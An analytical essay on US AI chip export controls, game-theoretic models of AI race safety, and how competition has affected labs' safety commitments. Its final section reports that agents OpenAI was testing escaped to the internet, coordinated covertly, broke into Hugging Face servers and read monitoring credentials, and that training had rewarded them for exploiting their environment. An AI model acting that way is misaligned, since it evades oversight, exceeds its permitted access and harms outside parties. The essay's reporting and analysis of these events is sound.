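For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them from data centres in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, although it had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

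On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s. National Law Review (2026) gives the fullest account of the details:

- Data centres that share work count as one, and access through a middleman counts too.
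- A data centre that takes on such customers later needs permission for chips it already has.
- Operators that already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier files the necessary report.

A supplier cannot plead ignorance either. If a data centre will not disclose who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

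A company that rented 12 million TPP of computing power and kept the chips at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need roughly seven months to match the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, and roughly seven years to match GPT-5. The threshold therefore allows research and small services but not training a frontier model in a reasonable time. A company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to use them for one large training run.

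BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The list now covers about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the sales monthly. Chip factories abroad now need a licence to ship certain advanced chips for any designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised, which makes it harder for a Chinese firm to have its designs made outside China.

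Finally, BIS repealed the "diffusion" rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which was never enforced. The rule would have divided countries into three tiers: close allies would have had almost free access to chips, embargoed countries would have had none, and dozens of countries in between would have had national caps. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) notes that buyers could still have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold for remote access.

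The new rule may not survive in its present form. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing. BIS itself had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that power, but Congress has not passed it. BIS has also not explained how it will judge applications, so a lenient administration could approve most of them.

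### Do the controls work?

The best argument for the controls is that a developer with fewer chips can train fewer and smaller models. There are early signs of this. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity. The remote-access rule was only about a week old by then, and existing operators still had most of their 90 days left, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Data centres may have become more cautious.

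The longer record is harder to interpret. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average under several years of controls, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence doubts that the controls are useful, given the Chinese models' recent gains. However, measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy as many chips as they liked. Nobody can observe that, but the models would very likely be better.

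Some restricted chips reach China anyway. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, made deals for chips worth $12 billion, some of which may have ended up in China. Smugglers can supply individual firms, but they would struggle to supply and maintain the huge clusters that American companies use to train their models.

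Copying is probably a bigger problem, because a developer only needs access to an American model to start collecting its outputs. In their September accusation, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA called Chinese developers' distillation "aggressive, malicious and targeted". American companies can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts and by hiding the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly already having trouble with such measures. Copying also helps a developer come close to the performance of the model it copies, but offers no obvious way to surpass it.

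Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model without needing to imitate it, and a lead of months would be gone in a day. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that BIS has abolished the 2025 rule's export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. That probably makes little difference to theft, since thieves would ignore the controls anyway. How well the companies guard their computers matters more. Chip controls would still be of some use after a theft, because China would need many chips to run the stolen model for millions of users or to train a successor.

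In the long run, the controls may also help China's chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", but he is defending his own government's policy. Beijing wanted self-reliance before the main controls existed and has since limited purchases of the H200, so lifting the controls would not necessarily win those customers back. On balance, the controls seem to delay China at first but make it a stronger competitor later. That is worthwhile if the next few years are decisive, but not if Ding is right that the contest will last for decades.

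### Can a lead of months be spent on safety?

People who want to stay ahead for the sake of safety, such as Aschenbrenner, hope to slow down at the critical moment without losing the race. In the September essay that angered Beijing, Amodei wrote that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If China keeps up its pace whatever the Americans do, an American lead of L months will last L / (1 − s) months after American developers slow to a fraction s of their normal speed. A seven-month lead would let them stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen, while a four-month lead, the smallest in Epoch AI's record, would let them stop for only four.

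China's pace would probably depend on America's, however. If Chinese developers rely on copying, they too would slow down once they had nothing new to copy, and the lead would last longer. This assumes American developers had already stopped selling access to their best models or learned to prevent distillation. Otherwise, Chinese developers could use the pause to copy models already on the market. Better protection of model weights would be just as necessary.

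No company could use the American lead to pause on its own. Google, Meta and OpenAI all rank between Anthropic and the best Chinese developer, so if Anthropic paused, they would overtake it long before China did. The leading companies would have to pause together, by agreement or under government orders. They would also need a plan for the time. Seven months might be enough to test a model thoroughly or repair a known fault, but not to solve an alignment problem that takes years of research.

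Someone would also have to decide when the lead was large enough to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from American policy that policymakers think a larger lead is always better, which would mean the right time to slow down never comes. She attributes this mostly to anxiety, fed by claims about Chinese talent, data and electricity, which would make little difference during a pause. She is persuasive about electricity, but too confident in saying that Epoch AI's index shows China "nowhere close to catching up". The gap has been as small as four months, which gives cautious people some reason to want a margin.

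The United States can widen its lead by developing AI faster at home, including by using AI to improve AI, but that brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to prepare for them. Chip controls and defences against copying slow China without speeding up the United States. This is the best safety argument for them, although they may also help to persuade Beijing that it has to race.

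## Why would rivals in a race take fewer precautions?

Precautions take time, and a developer that spends too long on them may lose to a rival that spends less. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this trade-off to work out how much a race reduces safety and what makes the reduction larger or smaller. The results follow from the models' assumptions rather than from observations of laboratories, but some are surprising, and they help identify which facts about the real race matter most.

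### The basic model

Much of the later work builds on a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
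- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill and resources matter compared with cutting corners. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if µ is 10 but nearly always does if µ is 0.1.

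Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory may know exactly how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. The equilibrium follows from asking what one team gains if it lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

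1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the extra chance of winning is worth εes/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. This costs it ε/n.
4. The team keeps cutting while the gain exceeds the cost, and stops when es/µ = 1/n.

Solving for s gives

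s = µ/(en)

if µ is less than en. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both have a safety level of 0.9, a team that drops to 0.89 gains about 0.009 in expected payoff from its better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the higher risk of disaster. It therefore lowers its safety, and so does its rival. They stop at 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both were completely safe. With five teams, the risk is 80%.

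### How knowledge changes the risk

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', then in a two-team race each chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the divisor is en − e + 1. The weakest teams therefore take the fewest precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment.

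If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap ∆ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must go below s − ∆. It would then win with an AI that works slightly less often than s − ∆. If it stays behind, the leader's AI is worth (1 − e)s to it. The second team is indifferent when

s − ∆ = (1 − e)s, or s = ∆/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most ∆/e. This supports the idea that a country can use a lead to take more precautions, at least when both sides can see the lead. It also shows that the same lead allows fewer precautions when the rivals fear each other more.

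The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams.

| µ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 (56%) | 5/12 (42%) |

The top row is easy to check. When two teams draw their capabilities between 0 and 1, the better one averages 2/3. If it knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half of that, or 1/3 on average. If both capabilities are public, it sets its safety level equal to its lead, which also averages 1/3, so the risk is 2/3 in both cases.

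In the middle row, knowledge raises the risk because weak teams learn that they have little to lose. Two teams that know nothing are completely safe, because a team that cut safety by ε would gain 0.5ε and lose 0.5ε. But a team that knows its capability is only 0.4 expects to win 20% of the time. Lower safety hurts it only when it wins, so the same cut would lose it only 0.2ε and still gain it 0.5ε, and it takes the risk. A stronger team cannot tell whether its rival is weak and reckless, so it has to cut safety as well to stay ahead.

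Public knowledge is most dangerous when the best teams are close in capability. The winner of a public race is careless whenever its nearest rival is close behind, even if both are strong, while a winner that knows only its own capability is careless only if every team is weak. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close. Once µ is large, doubling it cuts the risk to a quarter under private knowledge, but only to about half under public knowledge. This is why public knowledge is worse in the middle row.

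Lower enmity reverses the order in the bottom row. Halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level when capabilities are public, up to the maximum of 1. When capabilities are private, it raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5, because a team that cannot see its rival's capabilities must still guard against the rival being reckless. At e = 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until µ reaches 5/3.

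The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues show that a race is always at least as safe when no team knows any team's strength, including its own, as when teams know more. But a team that already knows its own strength may become more careful when it learns its rivals', so the abstract goes too far in saying that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other. Publishing test results could therefore make a race safer if the rivals are moderate and there is a clear gap between them, but more dangerous if they are bitter and nearly level.

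### Where the assumptions matter

The assumption of a single winner fits commercial AI poorly, since followers are often only months behind. Losing is less harmful when a team can still catch up, which in the model means lower enmity and more safety. The assumption is more reasonable for a race to superintelligence, if the first to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The teams also choose their safety level only once. Real developers can respond to what a rival does, so they can reward restraint and punish haste. Leaving this out makes the model too pessimistic about cooperation. The model is also too optimistic in one respect, because only the winner can cause a disaster. At e = 1 with public knowledge, the second team takes no precautions, but this does no harm because it never finishes its AI. A real laboratory in second place might already have trained and tested something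 dangerous.

Finally, the model assumes that each added unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise treats safety as reducing capability. For some precautions this is plainly wrong. A programming assistant that follows instructions reliably is safer and also easier to sell, and a serious accident could delay a company more than careful testing would have. Competition gives developers reasons to take precautions like these. The model applies to precautions without such benefits, such as a long delay before release to look for faults that customers may never notice.

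### Luck, losers and different governments

Better teams don't always win, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the 2013 model to allow for luck. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the race's "decisiveness". At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and a 99% chance at m = 50, and as m grows without limit the model becomes the 2013 one.

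Luck generally makes a race safer, because a state has less reason to accept danger when the extra speed may not help it win. Luck also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. This rule is hard to apply because governments would have to agree on when the end was near. The researchers admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure, and suggest that it depends partly on how fast people expect progress to be. Exaggerated claims that AGI is imminent could therefore make both sides less careful.

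In the model, the race is more dangerous when the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems before one of them won. Part of the benefit of each state's precautions then goes to its rival, so each is tempted to leave the effort to the other, and the state that loses is usually the less careful one.

In this model, enmity can come from an old rivalry between states or from a technology so powerful that losing the race would be a disaster in itself. The paper's example is a race to build a better fighter jet, which need not lead to much corner-cutting even between bitter enemies, because losing it changes little. By the same reasoning, a government that comes to believe the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage will take more risks, even if it dislikes its rival no more than before.

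The model also lets governments differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to fear one more than autocracies do, mainly because democracies have tended to take more care to avoid casualties in war. If so, an autocracy takes fewer precautions, and a democracy racing against it takes fewer than it would against another democracy. The democracy therefore loses some of the extra caution that advocates of a democratic victory often assume will survive the race. But evidence about casualties in war is a weak basis for predicting how any government would treat the risk of losing control of an AI, which would threaten the leaders as well as the public.

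The same paper cites an earlier model by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap between rivals lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. Whether a lead makes the race safer may therefore depend on how desperate it makes the other side.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In the original, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they stay silent than if both betray. In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag as long as he trusts the other to stay.

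*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), shows that one simple game can take either form. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either or both accelerate, each country faces an expected harm of c from a more dangerous AGI.

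Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. A country that accelerates alone then expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c, which is 7 if c = 1 and 5 if c = 3. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Stag hunt (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

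With c = 1, acceleration pays whatever the rival does, so both accelerate and get 5 instead of 6. With c = 3, the best reply to restraint is restraint, and the best reply to acceleration is acceleration. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, but it has the structure of a stag hunt. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt if c is larger. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the harm. In the example it is 2.

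Trust matters only in the stag hunt. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 2/c. If the expected harm, c, is 3, the country needs to be more than 67% sure, but if c is 10, it needs to be only more than 20% sure. Better evidence about the dangers of AI can therefore substitute to some extent for better ways to check on a rival, and vice versa. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint is worthless unless something else changes the payoffs.

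Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. They say the assumptions that make racing attractive, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make it extremely dangerous. They are probably right that a government which takes superintelligence seriously should fear it more. But such a government should also value winning more, which raises A − B along with c, so belief in superintelligence alone doesn't determine which game the two countries are playing.

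A more specific weakness of the RAND game is that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second adds no danger by joining in. If two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one, holding back could be the better choice even without cooperation. Suppose c is 3 when one country accelerates and 6 when both do. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 0 by accelerating too and 1 by holding back. The usual objection that restraint is pointless if China races, or if America does, assumes that the second racer adds little danger. That is reasonable if the first AGI decides the outcome, but less so if each new system could escape control.

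The two governments may also see different payoffs. If Beijing thinks c is 1 and Washington thinks it is 3, Beijing will accelerate regardless, and Washington will follow if it understands this. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs, and list this as a limitation of their model. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), found that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

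### When rivals can go slower together

Players can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly. Suppose both countries in the example with c = 1 hold back, and each threatens to accelerate for good if the other does. If we ignore any payoffs before AGI arrives, holding back is worth 6 to each country. A country that breaks the arrangement gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond, and 5 otherwise. Holding back is therefore better if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival can respond is below 50%. The arrangement becomes less stable as AGI gets closer, and more stable if each side can detect cheating quickly.

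*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a richer version with two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk unless the more capable company exceeds the level that safety research can handle, at which point there is a constant danger of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research. A company's profit grows at rate α as it improves its own AI and shrinks at rate β as its rival improves, with α greater than β.

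Consider the simplest case, in which the danger per unit of time is a fixed number λ whenever AI is ahead of safety. The results are as follows:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger, and the companies cannot sustain pacing from a level start.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can be stable, but always racing cannot, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

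With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, while permanent racing is worth only 0.345. Both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about if the other is determined to race. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because companies give up less growth by pacing. For example, if g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

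Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice that a company has sped up until the product appears. With the same numbers, a company gets 0.40 from pacing. If it breaks away, it gets 0.345 if its rival notices at once and starts racing, but 0.417 if its rival never notices. Pacing is therefore the better choice when detection is immediate, but not when the rival never finds out. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem. When the danger is high, each company wants to stop only if its rival stops, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give way.

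This need not contradict the 2013 result that knowledge can be dangerous, because teams use knowledge differently in the two models. In the 2013 model, teams act once and use what they know to decide how many precautions to skip. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping to an arrangement. Transparency is therefore most valuable when rivals have already agreed, openly or tacitly, to slow down. Without such an arrangement, it may only show them that the race is close.

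Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But governments care about more than profit. A government that counted the public's losses from a disaster would have more reason to slow down than a company that counted only its own losses, while a government that feared subjugation by its rival would have less reason to do so.

### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

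Even a company without rivals would have some reason to hurry, because earlier profits are worth more than later ones. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate this impatience from the effects of competition. His model has three laboratories and covers the period from AI that can automate programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the main example, racing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

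Competition speeds them up in two ways. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory also ignores part of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy all three businesses but it counts only the loss of its own. Gan measured each effect by removing it from the model:

- Without the prize for speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. That is 91% of the reduction a common limit would achieve, so on this measure the prize explains nearly all of the difference.
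- If each laboratory first takes full account of the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the prize as well brings it down to 6%, so the prize now explains only 39% of the difference.

The two orders average 65%. The order matters so much because the two effects reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize.

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the model produced that figure. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain a given speed if its other assumptions held, not whether competition is what makes real laboratories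 hurry. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the prize's average share falls from 65% to 44%. The common limit is also extreme, leaving just 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. A limit that can delay the laboratories by at most 12 months still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Some of the other results depend less on exact figures. When every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but the laboratories offset part of the gain by racing faster. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a limit on all of them, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things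 out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. The audits could make development safer, but in the model they would not slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much as before by arriving early.

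## Has competition reduced safety work in practice?

Competition has led AI companies to weaken some of their safety promises. It is harder to tell whether competition has also reduced their safety work, because they publish few figures and rarely explain why they shortened a test. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic even interrupted some of their training for safety reasons. In American politics, the race with China has become a common argument against safety laws.

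The evidence varies in strength. An executive who says competition forced a decision may be excusing one he wanted to make anyway. A rewritten safety rule is better evidence, because outsiders can compare the old text with the new. Figures on the time and money spent on safety work would be better still, and the strongest evidence would be an accident that investigators had traced to haste.

### Promises that depend on rivals

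In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it tests models for dangerous abilities and decides on safeguards. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly admitted that it was adjusting its rules, checked that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause about rivals.

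The conditions require OpenAI to keep its safety standards above its rival's, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI may lower them. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it looks. Once one dangerous system is on the market, another may add little to the total danger, so each company that follows could argue that its own system makes no meaningful difference.

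Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge made in the 2023 original. That pledge required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes in the July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

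Anthropic's reasoning resembles the formal models of racing. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected competition to make it harmful, though it concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

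Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, but its list of promises does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
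| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides case by case for models below that level.

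Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

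The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the change, points out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the company's honesty but concluded that it was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Both can be right, since Anthropic had reserved the option to revise its commitments in a race and then used it. The change is good evidence that competition weakens commitments about the future, but not that Anthropic's products became less safe in February, because the company also promised to maintain or improve the safeguards already in use.

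Competition has also spread some precautions. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies try to match one another's safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic says it could implement these safeguards on its own but may not be able to implement the next ones alone. This is roughly what one would expect if competition mainly discourages the more demanding precautions.

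### Time, money and staff

The evidence on testing time is suggestive but thin. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company has automated part of its testing, which could explain some of the reduction, but newer models can do more than GPT-4 could, so testers have more to check. According to Fortune, OpenAI's 2025 revision of the framework also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. OpenAI may have done this to save time, or because it thought other risks mattered more.

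OpenAI has put more computing power into at least one precaution. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a lot for a company short of computing power. But OpenAI added the monitoring after a serious accident, so it is weak evidence that the company would have done as much without one.

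Better figures could settle much of this. If a laboratory published how many days outsiders had to test each model, researchers could check whether that number fell when a rival was about to release a model. The share of computing power that goes to safety research would also be useful, provided all laboratories counted it the same way, because a company can easily label work on product reliability as safety research.

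Rendall and colleagues argue that racing also harms safety work by encouraging secrecy and making it harder for rivals to cooperate on research. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is relevant to the point about secrecy. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and the researchers called this a pretext. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, and added that "talking to METR was my job."

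Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns, and says it agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. Even if the researchers are right, nobody has shown that competition was the motive. But the case illustrates how competition can conflict with outside review. Reviewers need to see how a company trains and monitors its models, which its competitors would also like to know. The fiercer the competition, the more reason a company has to treat a conversation with a reviewer as a possible leak.

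### Did haste cause the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. If haste makes laboratories careless, one might expect to find signs of it here. The main events, as later accounts describe them, were these:

- Late May: an OpenAI team noticed that models in testing were using a flaw to reach the open internet.
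- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents moving around the network with the help of an improvised message board. The staff on call let the evaluation continue.
- July: the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.
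- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly a day later.

The two early warnings come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the July dates come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

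Neither of the two main investigations tried to determine whether OpenAI had moved too fast. OpenAI focused its technical report on technical lessons and left its incident-response procedures to a separate review, though it conceded that it could have acted earlier on some of the signals. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. The three investigators, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

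METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which it thinks could take weeks or months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for them, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. These mostly concern the model. To understand the role of competition, an investigator would also have to ask whether a release date depended on the evaluation and what staff thought the consequences of stopping would be.

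The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation run is the best clue available. Pressure to finish could well explain it, but 27 June was a Saturday, and the people on call may have misjudged a strange alert. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, a fault that could occur in a laboratory with no rivals. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. All three companies may have been rushing, or such agents may be difficult to contain even for a patient developer.

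So the case shows that a leading laboratory missed serious warnings. It does not show that competition was the reason.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour after the intrusion is some of the best evidence that competition leaves room for caution. In August it paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which requires stronger safeguards. Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again.

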